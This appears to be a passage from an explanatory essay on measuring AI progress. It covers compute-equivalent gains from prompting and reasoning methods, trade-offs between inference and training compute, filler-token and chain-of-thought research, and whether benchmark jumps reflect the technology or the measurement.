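Estimates become absurd when the curve of score against training compute is nearly flat. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers with the mathematical notation left intact. Combined with majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer, this fine-tuning had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 1,200,000 on the MATH benchmark and 6 on GSM8K. On AQuA, a 175-billion-parameter model did worse than a 52-billion-parameter one, so the fitted line sloped downwards. The estimated gain from a chain of thought was therefore 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute, although the technique helped most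 on AQuA. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate meaningless.

### Estimates for common methods

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a smaller model using a method such as few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, beat a larger model without it. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with few-shot prompting beat the 175-billion-parameter version without it. The larger version had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain from few-shot prompting was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

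| Method | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | About 10 times |
| Verification: a trained model picks the best of 100 answers | GSM8K | More than 26 | About 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | HumanEval | More than 10 | About 80 times |
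| Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, maths and dates | More than 20 | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human demonstrations and ratings | Following instructions | More than 3,900 | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed methods raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. When a method needed fine-tuning, it typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training run.

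The minimum values depend on which models happened to exist. For example, comparing two of PaLM's three sizes can only give a ratio of about 8, 9 or 67. The figure of 26 appears twice in the table because both comparisons used GPT-3 models of about the same two sizes, so the repetition isn't evidence that few-shot prompting and verification are equally useful.

The gains are also measured from different baselines. Davidson and colleagues count few-shot prompting as an enhancement and compare it with a prompt that has no examples. But few-shot prompting was the standard protocol for GPT-3 and in HELM's early years, and it is the baseline for the chain-of-thought gain. The baseline for verification was a model already fine-tuned on maths problems. A compute-equivalent gain therefore needs to be reported with its baseline protocol. Applying the few-shot gain of 26 to a chart of few-shot scores,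 for example, would count the worked examples twice.

The baseline can even change the apparent rate of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same measure to changes in training and shows this with a series of ever larger Transformers, the design behind current language models, that all share one refinement. In the paper's extrapolation, the series' gain grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is LSTMs, an older design, but stays at 2 when the baseline is ordinary Transformers. The gain over LSTMs grows even though the Transformer design never changes, because LSTMs make poorer use of the growing compute.

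### How the figure varies with model size

Few of the published minimums show how large the gain was. For chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, the minimum is about 9 times the training compute, because the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with a chain of thought beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without one. PaLM's training compute was proportional to its size, since every version was trained on the same number of tokens. A point estimate requires extending the standard-prompt curve to scores that no PaLM model reached with that prompt. The table uses the scores that Wei and colleagues reported and extends the curve with either a straight line or a logistic curve through the standard-prompt scores of the two larger models.

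| PaLM model | Points gained | Compute-equivalent gain, straight line | Compute-equivalent gain, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | −0.8 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| 62 billion | +20.3 | About 200 | About 66 |
| 540 billion | +39.0 | About 26,000 | About 230 |

The gain depends heavily on model size, and for the largest model, two reasonable curves give values about a hundredfold apart.

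Davidson and colleagues point out that it is equally valid to define the gain as how much less compute a model with the method needs to match one without it. By interpolation, a PaLM model with about 24 billion parameters and a chain of thought would match the 540-billion-parameter model's standard score with about 23 times less compute. This is the safest of the three figures for the largest model, because it only requires estimating performance at sizes between those of existing models.

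If the gain varies with scale, a single number is a poor summary. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute. In their experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Estimates based on PaLM probably also overstate the value of a chain of thought. Google trained the largest version on too little data for its size, so the extra compute raised its scores less than it could have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models at 52 billion parameters, a chain of thought was equivalent to only 1.2 to 2 times the training compute on seven of eight benchmarks, the exception being AQuA. Most of those benchmarks involve little mathematics, which may explain part of the difference. A gain equivalent to more than 9 times the compute is therefore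 credible for multi-step maths problems but not for the technique in general.

### Narrow gains and combined gains

More training compute usually improves a model at most tasks, whereas many of these methods help with only a few. Toolformer did not significantly improve at translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. InstructGPT gained nothing on many standard language tests. A method that improves one benchmark score as much as 20 times the training compute would is therefore worth much less than a model trained with 20 times the compute.

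The choice of results also pushes the estimates up. Researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well, and Davidson and colleagues normally kept the highest estimate for each benchmark.

These figures shouldn't be multiplied together, because gains overlap when methods correct the same mistakes. Multiplying them would make few-shot prompting, a chain of thought and verification together equivalent to more than 26 × 9 × 26, or about 6,000, times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues expected the combined gain to be lower than the product, but had too little data to test this. In one of their examples, the developers of the programming model AlphaCode added six methods one after another. The success rate of the one-billion-parameter version rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six steps lowered it slightly. The overall gain was equivalent to about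 six times the training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from separate changes to training multiply. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but they measured a combined gain of 7.9. Prompting methods may combine differently, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on them.

### Estimates for reasoning models

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the gain from training models to reason at length before they answer. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. According to this curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match the reasoning model o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across that test and two sets of maths problems, the gains of early reasoning models were equivalent to roughly 10 times as much training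 compute.

For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, again with a central value of about 10. They rest on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to this training and half to longer thinking, so each contributed a factor of about 3. Only the gain from longer thinking comes from a change of protocol, since an evaluator can switch extended thinking on or off in the same model.

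A factor of 10 is large by the standards of the field. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies frequently find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and only occasionally 10 times. But about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

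These figures don't establish a trend. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the estimate for reasoning models beside those of Davidson and colleagues, which it summarises as usually equivalent to 5 to 30 times the training compute per method. It concludes that developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable growth rate.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

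Many of these methods use extra inference compute to get a higher score, so they imply an exchange rate between inference and training compute. Researchers usually express it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Verification used about 200 times the inference compute (2.3 orders) and matched the gain from more than 26 times the training compute (1.4 orders). Replacing each order of training compute therefore took at most 1.6 orders of inference compute. The same calculation gives at most 1.9 for LATS. For AlphaCode, it gives at most 1.5, because a small version that wrote a million programs per problem beat a version that was trained with 100 times the compute but wrote only a thousand.

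These results fit the most commonly cited estimate, from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), that increasing inference compute by 1 to 2 orders of magnitude can save about 1 order of magnitude of training compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the same rate, with each order of magnitude of inference compute equivalent to 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of training compute.

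Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that offsetting a tenfold reduction in training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The estimate is based on the number of tokens that leading models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the published estimate seems slightly too high even on its own data.

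Counting tokens also overstates the extra computation, because a smaller model does less computation per token. If both models had the most efficient size for their training compute, the one trained with a tenth as much would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters. Using 14 times as many tokens would then take it only about 4.5 times as much computation. This correction is rough because many recent models are smaller than the most efficient size.

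The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. On every benchmark he examined, extra tokens eventually stopped helping, so inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point.

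The conversion rate may be very different for compute spent on reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart of o1's results on AIME, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is roughly half the first, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats this figure with caution because the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and because better algorithms can make the training curve much steeper.

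In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same inference budget, so smaller models got more attempts at each problem. One attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as ten by a 7-billion-parameter model. They found that, under this budget, the best way to divide a given amount of training compute was to train a much smaller model on far more data than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. All the models they trained had fewer than a billion parameters, and they scored them by pass@k.

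Even if we knew exactly how much training compute a better protocol is worth, the cheaper option would depend on the number of answers, because a developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Suppose that a plain answer costs a tenth of a cent, and that verification improves performance as much as 26 times the training compute would, but makes each answer cost 200 times as much. The larger training run would cost an extra $1.25 billion, while verification would add about 20 cents per answer. Ignoring the higher running costs of a larger model, the training run would pay for itself only after about 6.3 billion answers. An evaluator with a thousand questions would spend about $200 on verification.

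## Whether extra text before the answer gives the model more computation

A new protocol can raise a score by better extracting what the model already computes, for example by asking for a single letter instead of a full sentence. The old score was then a poor measurement of the same system. A new protocol can also raise a score by letting the model do more computation before it answers, in which case the two scores measure different systems with the same parameters. Much of the gain from a chain of thought could in principle come from this extra computation, because a model that must answer immediately can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.

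### How many steps fit before an immediate answer

A transformer passes every token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the calculation at one position can use the previous layer's results from that position and all earlier ones. A longer prompt therefore adds calculations that run in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. If each step needs the result of the one before, the model can do only about as many steps as it has layers before it produces its first token. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 94 layers, so it gets 94 rounds of calculation before an immediate answer, however long the question is.

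Writing intermediate tokens lifts this limit. The model chooses each token after the last layer, and that token enters the first layer at the next position. After 100 written tokens, the answer can depend on a chain of about 9,400 rounds.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups repeatedly, and the model has to give the final order. It could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 moves and 20 for a million. Longer sequences of moves need more rounds, so a model with a fixed number of layers would eventually have too few. If the model writes down the order after every move, it needs only one easy step at a time.

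### What the theorems prove

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems transformers can solve as the input length *n* grows, depending on how many tokens they may write before answering. Earlier proofs had placed transformers that answer at once inside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve.

| Tokens written before the answer | Rough number for n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
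|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can recognise |
| Proportional to n² | 1 million | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | – | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The cup problem can be described this way, with the 120 possible orders of the cups as the states. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer writes the machine's current state as a token, then uses that token and the next input symbol to find the next state.

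*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision. Without a chain of thought, such a transformer can't tell whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. A transformer that writes *T* tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can, by writing the output of one gate per token. According to a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

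The limits on immediate answers hold for every setting of the parameters, so training can't remove them. To conclude that the model can't solve the cup problem with an immediate answer, we must also assume that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that training may not find them, and their constructions also need a slightly modified transformer.

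The limits also concern inputs that keep getting longer, while benchmark questions have a bounded length. A model with 94 layers might easily handle a school maths problem with five steps. So if a model scores low on GSM8K when it has to answer immediately, the theorems don't establish that the cause is too few sequential steps.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. One version learned to write out intermediate results and read them back. A control version learned to predict the same results but never received them as input, so it had the extra information during training without the extra steps. On a task equivalent to the cup problem, only the version that read its results back did well. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the level of guessing among five options. On addition modulo 7, which needs little depth, the control also did well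 unless the sequences were long. For these small models, the benefit came from the extra steps. But they had trained only on such tasks, so we can't tell from this experiment how a general language model uses its chain of thought.

### Dots, and reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues tried to find out which feature of their prompts produced the gains on large models. They tested several variations on LaMDA 137B:

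| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters (two words) | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 50.2% |
| Equation, then the answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% | 99.6% |

With the dots prompt, the model wrote as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The scores stayed close to the baseline, so adding tokens regardless of their content was not enough for this model. Extra computation could still be the explanation, because dots add the wrong kind. Li and colleagues explain that a dot is the same whatever the model has just calculated, so it carries no result back to the first layer, and the longest chain of steps stays as short as before.

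Putting the reasoning after the answer tests a different explanation, that worked solutions in the prompt merely remind the model of relevant knowledge. If that were true, this order should have helped just as much, because the prompt still contained all the worked solutions. It didn't, so the model had to write its own reasoning before answering to get the benefit.

Having the model write only an equation before answering helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, whose questions are harder to turn directly into an equation. The content of the text therefore matters as well as its timing. These results fit the theory that written steps extend the computation, but they also fit the simpler theory that a model is better at small, familiar steps than at one large step.

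### Filler in a model trained to use it

Researchers call meaningless text "filler" when it comes before an answer. Each filler token passes through all the model's layers and can draw on the question, so the model can do more calculations in parallel, though not more sequential steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for a task on which filler would help.

The main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of numbers and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, three numbers do, because 10, 73 and 27 give 0 in both columns. A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. The model can therefore use each dot to add one pair in one layer and look for a matching third number in the next, processing all the dots in parallel.

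Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit items, it scored 100% with filler. A model trained to answer immediately scored 66%, close to chance, even though it made five times as many passes through the data. With six items, both could learn the task. This result suggests that filler extends what a transformer can do within TC⁰, though it can't take a transformer outside that class.

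The model learned to use filler only under special conditions. Half of its training examples contained written solutions that broke the problem into independent sums, which is the method it would need when using filler. Training on filler alone gave no benefit. Training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, also gave no benefit in eight of nine runs. A model therefore seemed unlikely to learn to use filler from ordinary text. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which filler made no difference to Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on ordinary question-answering and maths benchmarks, but they warn against assuming the same of larger models.

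### Filler and repetition in commercial models

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, repeated the test on newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 could already answer 80% to 90% of some well-known competition sets without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggested that it had memorised them. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 mostly easy competition problems. In the prompt, he gave the model ten solved examples and told it to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, he also started the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for reasoning.

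He then followed the problem with either filler, which was a count from 1 to 300, or four more copies of the problem.

| Model | Problem once | With filler | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.2% | – | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
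| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |

Chance alone would produce either of Opus 4.5's gains less than once in a million tests. The gains were larger on generated arithmetic problems, where counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to show a measurable benefit.

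Filler still improves scores much less than reasoning does. With up to 12,000 tokens for reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, and filler produced only about an eighth of the improvement that reasoning did. On the arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, whereas repeating the problem instead raised it to 68.3%.

### Rival explanations

Extra parallel computation is only one possible reason for these gains. A reader of Greenblatt's work suggested that announcing the filler in the prompt might have signalled that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 and found that the gain evidently came from the filler itself. The model scored 45.8% when he announced filler but supplied none, almost the same as with neither, and 50.4% when he supplied filler without announcing it.

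Repeating the prompt can help for a separate reason. A language model reads from left to right, so the early words of a prompt can't draw on later ones. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without the question as context. In a second copy, every word can draw on the whole first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested repetition on seven models in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Repeating the whole prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened none. The multiple-choice gains were larger when the options came first. In an extreme case, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97% on a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50.

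Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt, but this did not improve results. For those models, the gain from repetition therefore came from the repeated text, not the extra length. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which also did not benefit from filler in Greenblatt's tests. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, had found that repeating only the question had no effect on three question-answering datasets. The results may differ because repeating only the question does not improve how the model processes a passage placed before it.

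### What happens at the filler positions

Two studies from July 2026 examined the internals of open-weight models to see what filler does. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used questions with a clear intermediate result, such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions that add two facts, like the one about tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points.

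Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues then translated the model's internal state at each filler position into the nearest words and numbers. On the two-fact sums, the first fact appeared early in the filler and the second later. The total appeared just before the answer, but only when the model got the question right. When it got the question wrong, it had usually retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

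To check that the answer depended on these internal states, the researchers ran pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied the states at the filler positions from one run into the other. On average, the answer to the question the states came from rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate outputs, and 13% of the time it became the model's answer. This is good evidence that computation at the filler positions contributes to the answer on these tasks, although the researchers chose tasks whose intermediate results are easy to find. The computation looked like the model's normal single pass spread over more positions rather than a written chain of thought.

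Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found a case that this explanation can't account for. They tested 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals and Fibonacci numbers, on Qwen3-235B. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers without worked examples, some of the benefit remained even after they blocked the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, so the model can't have been using those positions to work on the question. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

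The best filler also depended on the rest of the prompt. The kinds that helped Qwen3-235B most when the prompt contained five or ten worked examples were the ones that hurt it most when there were none. Some fillers disrupted the output. Lists of words reduced a newer Qwen model's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

### A gap that depends on the model

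Baherwani and colleagues also gave 13 models the same filler, a count from 1 to 100, with ten worked examples. These are five of the results:

| Model | Arithmetic, before and after | Multiplication, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
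| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

The same change of protocol raised one model's score by ten points or more and did not raise another's at all. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. Qwen3-235B had plenty, but counting did not raise its score, although other fillers did.

The elicitation gap therefore depends partly on the model. An evaluator who stopped using filler because it did not help GPT-3.5 would have underestimated Opus 4.5 by about six points under otherwise identical conditions. A negative result on one generation of models is weak evidence about the next. Release date does not reliably predict the benefit either, since GPT-5.1 gained nothing from filler or repetition, while the older Claude 3 Opus gained from repetition.

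When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt made no significant difference in 22 of 28 tests. Repetition would therefore add little to scores on a benchmark that already allows reasoning.

Repeating the problem in the prompt, however, changes the apparent rate of progress on a chart of immediate answers. In Greenblatt's data, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is 10.4 points when the problem appears once and 14.5 points when it appears five times.

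## Whether the jumps belong to the technology or to the measurement

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9% without any retraining. One could interpret the 39-point gain as an advance in AI, or as a sign that the model already had an ability the old prompt didn't elicit. The same question arises whenever a new prompt, scaffold or token budget raises the scores of many models at once.

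### Three records of progress

The answer depends partly on which record of progress someone has in mind:

- The contemporary record gives each model's score at its release, under the protocol that was standard at the time.
- The best-known record gives the highest score that anyone had reached by each date, with any model and any method.
- The re-measured record gives each model's score with today's best method, plotted at the model's release date.

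Suppose a developer releases one model a year. In year 4, shortly after model D comes out, somebody discovers a better prompt, and a year later evaluators make it their standard. These numbers are invented:

| Year | Model | Score with old prompt | Contemporary record | Best-known record | Re-measured record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | B | 14% | 14% | 14% | 32% |
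| 3 | C | 18% | 18% | 18% | 44% |
| 4 | D | 22% | 22% | 56% | 56% |
| 5 | E | 26% | 68% | 68% | 68% |

The best-known record rises by 4 points a year and then jumps by 38 points in year 4. The contemporary record jumps by 46 points in year 5, when evaluators change their standard prompt. The re-measured record rises by 12 points every year and has no jump.

The jump comes from moving between two smooth lines. Removing the jump doesn't bring back the old trend, because the re-measured line is three times as steep as the old prompt's. A forecaster who had extrapolated 4 points a year would have been wrong about both the slope and the level.

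Re-measuring doesn't always remove the jump. If the new prompt had helped only models D and E, the re-measured record would be 10%, 14%, 18%, 56% and 68%, the same as the best-known record.

Real charts often mix these records. ARC Prize's list of ARC-AGI-3 scores works like the contemporary record, since the test setup changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made a kind of re-measured record by giving 56 older and newer models the same training before the test. Re-measured records are hard to maintain because companies retire old models and every new method makes the record out of date. They can also be unfair to old models, because researchers develop today's methods on today's models. GPT-3, for example, could read only 2,048 tokens at once, which leaves little room for long reasoning.

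### The case for measurement

People who attribute a jump to measurement can argue that the model's weights did not change, that curves redrawn with the new method can be smooth, and that the size of the gain was sometimes predictable. If all three claims hold, the technology did not change suddenly, and people only learned something about it.

A new prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but training the model to reason at length does, so the argument that the weights are unchanged can't cover the whole gain from reasoning models such as o1. Even for prompts, the argument is weaker than it seems, because weights do nothing until someone runs them in a particular way. A faster sorting algorithm doesn't change the processor it runs on, but most people would still call the algorithm technical progress. Similarly, a chain of thought lets the same network carry out a longer sequence of calculations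 than it could if it answered immediately.

Some re-drawn curves, such as PaLM's on GSM8K, are smooth, but others, such as LaMDA's, are not. A smooth curve across model sizes is also weak evidence about what happened over time, because nobody could have drawn PaLM's before chain-of-thought prompting existed.

The claim about predictability has the same weakness, since Ruan and colleagues could forecast the gain from chain-of-thought prompting only because the technique already existed.

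### The case for technology

The argument that the jumps belong to the technology is that somebody had to invent the method that produced them, it works only on capable models, it costs more to run, and users could not do the task before.

Some of these inventions took very little work, but that is a poor guide to whether they were new. People had been prompting GPT-3 for well over a year before chain-of-thought prompting became widely known, even though Wei and colleagues needed to write only eight worked examples by hand. Training PaLM, by comparison, had taken about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If a page of text is enough to unlock an ability, almost all of the work that produced the ability must have gone into the model, but someone still had to invent the prompting method.

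There is good evidence that some methods need a capable model. In their 2022 paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. One of their examples is instruction tuning, which in an early study lowered the scores of models with up to 8 billion parameters and helped only at around 100 billion. Another is having a model judge whether its own answers are true, which beat the standard method only at 52 billion parameters. On this view, part of the advance is having a model that can use the technique.

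However, such thresholds can fall as methods improve. The same paper notes that another team soon got instruction tuning to work in an 11-billion-parameter model, and that human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to much larger models. Fine-tuning to write out intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition in models as small as 40 million parameters. An early threshold may therefore reflect a crude version of the method rather than the size the ability requires.

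The point about inference compute is right when a method needs far more of it. The score from a test that allowed only a short answer was accurate for the amount of compute used. But using more compute is not in itself a technical advance, and some gains, such as those from lowering the temperature, require no extra compute.

In practice, someone who gave the model a maths problem with the old prompt usually got a wrong answer. It's less clear that the model would have failed if the user had known what to write. The chain-of-thought study can't settle this for the original GPT-3 of 2020, because the largest GPT-3 model it tested came from a later release.

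### When "both" is an answer

Saying that a jump belongs to both the technology and the measurement can be a way to avoid the question. It becomes a real answer when it splits the gain. In the invented example, the best-known score rose by 38 points between year 3 and year 4:

- Using model D with the old prompt would have added 4 points.
- Using the new prompt on model C would have added 26 points.
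- The other 8 points appear only when someone uses the new prompt on the new model.

The 4 points clearly belong to the new model, but the 8 points come from combining the model and the method, so any rule that credits them all to one or the other is arbitrary. If the prompt had helped only models D and E, the split would have been 4, 0 and 34, and almost the whole jump would have needed both the model and the method.

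The dispute is over the 26 points, because they come from using a new method on an old model. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) suggests separating methods that let a system use more of the capability it already has, such as reasoning, search, checking and larger budgets, from those that can change what it has to work with, such as tools, retrieval and new observations. By this standard, a model that answers correctly after working through the problem has used only the capability it already had, unlike an agent that gains a new fact from the web.

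This distinction is helpful in extreme cases. The instruction that made Claude 3 reply with a single letter corrected the measurement, while web access changes the system being measured. Chains of thought are harder to classify because they add computation but no outside information. The score without them was too low if the permitted protocols include written reasoning, but correct if they allow only an immediate answer.

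### The dispute over emergent abilities

A separate argument about jumps in scaling curves is about why a larger model can suddenly do something that a smaller one can't under the same protocol. PaLM's 39-point gain, however, was a jump over time on one fixed model. The two kinds of jump need different explanations, although people often discuss them together.

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On a chart, scores stay near the guessing level up to some size and then rise well above it. Their examples include:

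- adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, which GPT-3 began to do at 13 billion parameters
- choosing truthful answers on TruthfulQA, where a DeepMind model called Gopher beat chance only at 280 billion
- Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where PaLM beat chance only at 540 billion

Benchmark scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise later, as they did on Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on it. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was to blame and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions, but PaLM later succeeded without that change.

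Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows. The chance of getting one token right is then

p(N) = e^(−(N/c)^α),

where *c* is positive and α is negative, so *p* rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens, the test gives credit only when all of them are right, and errors are independent, then

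accuracy ≈ p(N)ᴸ.

In this invented example, five models of increasing size write a five-digit answer, and each model is 20 points better than the last at getting a single digit right:

| Model | Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 4.25 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 35% | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 55% | 2.25 | 5% |
| 4 | 75% | 1.25 | 24% |
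| 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for the first two models and then rises sharply. With only 100 test questions, both small models would probably score zero and seem to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on multiplication and addition with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, scores improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact matches. Among the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. They also produced artificial jumps in image models, for example by giving credit only if a network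 classified every image in a set correctly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some reported emergent abilities seem to be artefacts of the analysis, but it doesn't rule out that language models can have such abilities.

### Replies to the metric argument

Wei replied in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful for being close. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the jump, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. A year later, forecasts by Ruan and colleagues partly supplied that evidence, although they relied on scores from other benchmarks rather than a smoother score for the same task.

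Many real tasks also give no partial credit because their steps depend on one another. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If an agent must get 50 steps right in a row, it will succeed 8% of the time at 95% reliability per step, 61% at 99% and 95% at 99.9%. The gradual improvement in reliability and the sharp rise in success are both real. The post also points out that we often don't know how to break a task into steps before we can solve it, so nobody may be measuring the quantity that improves gradually.

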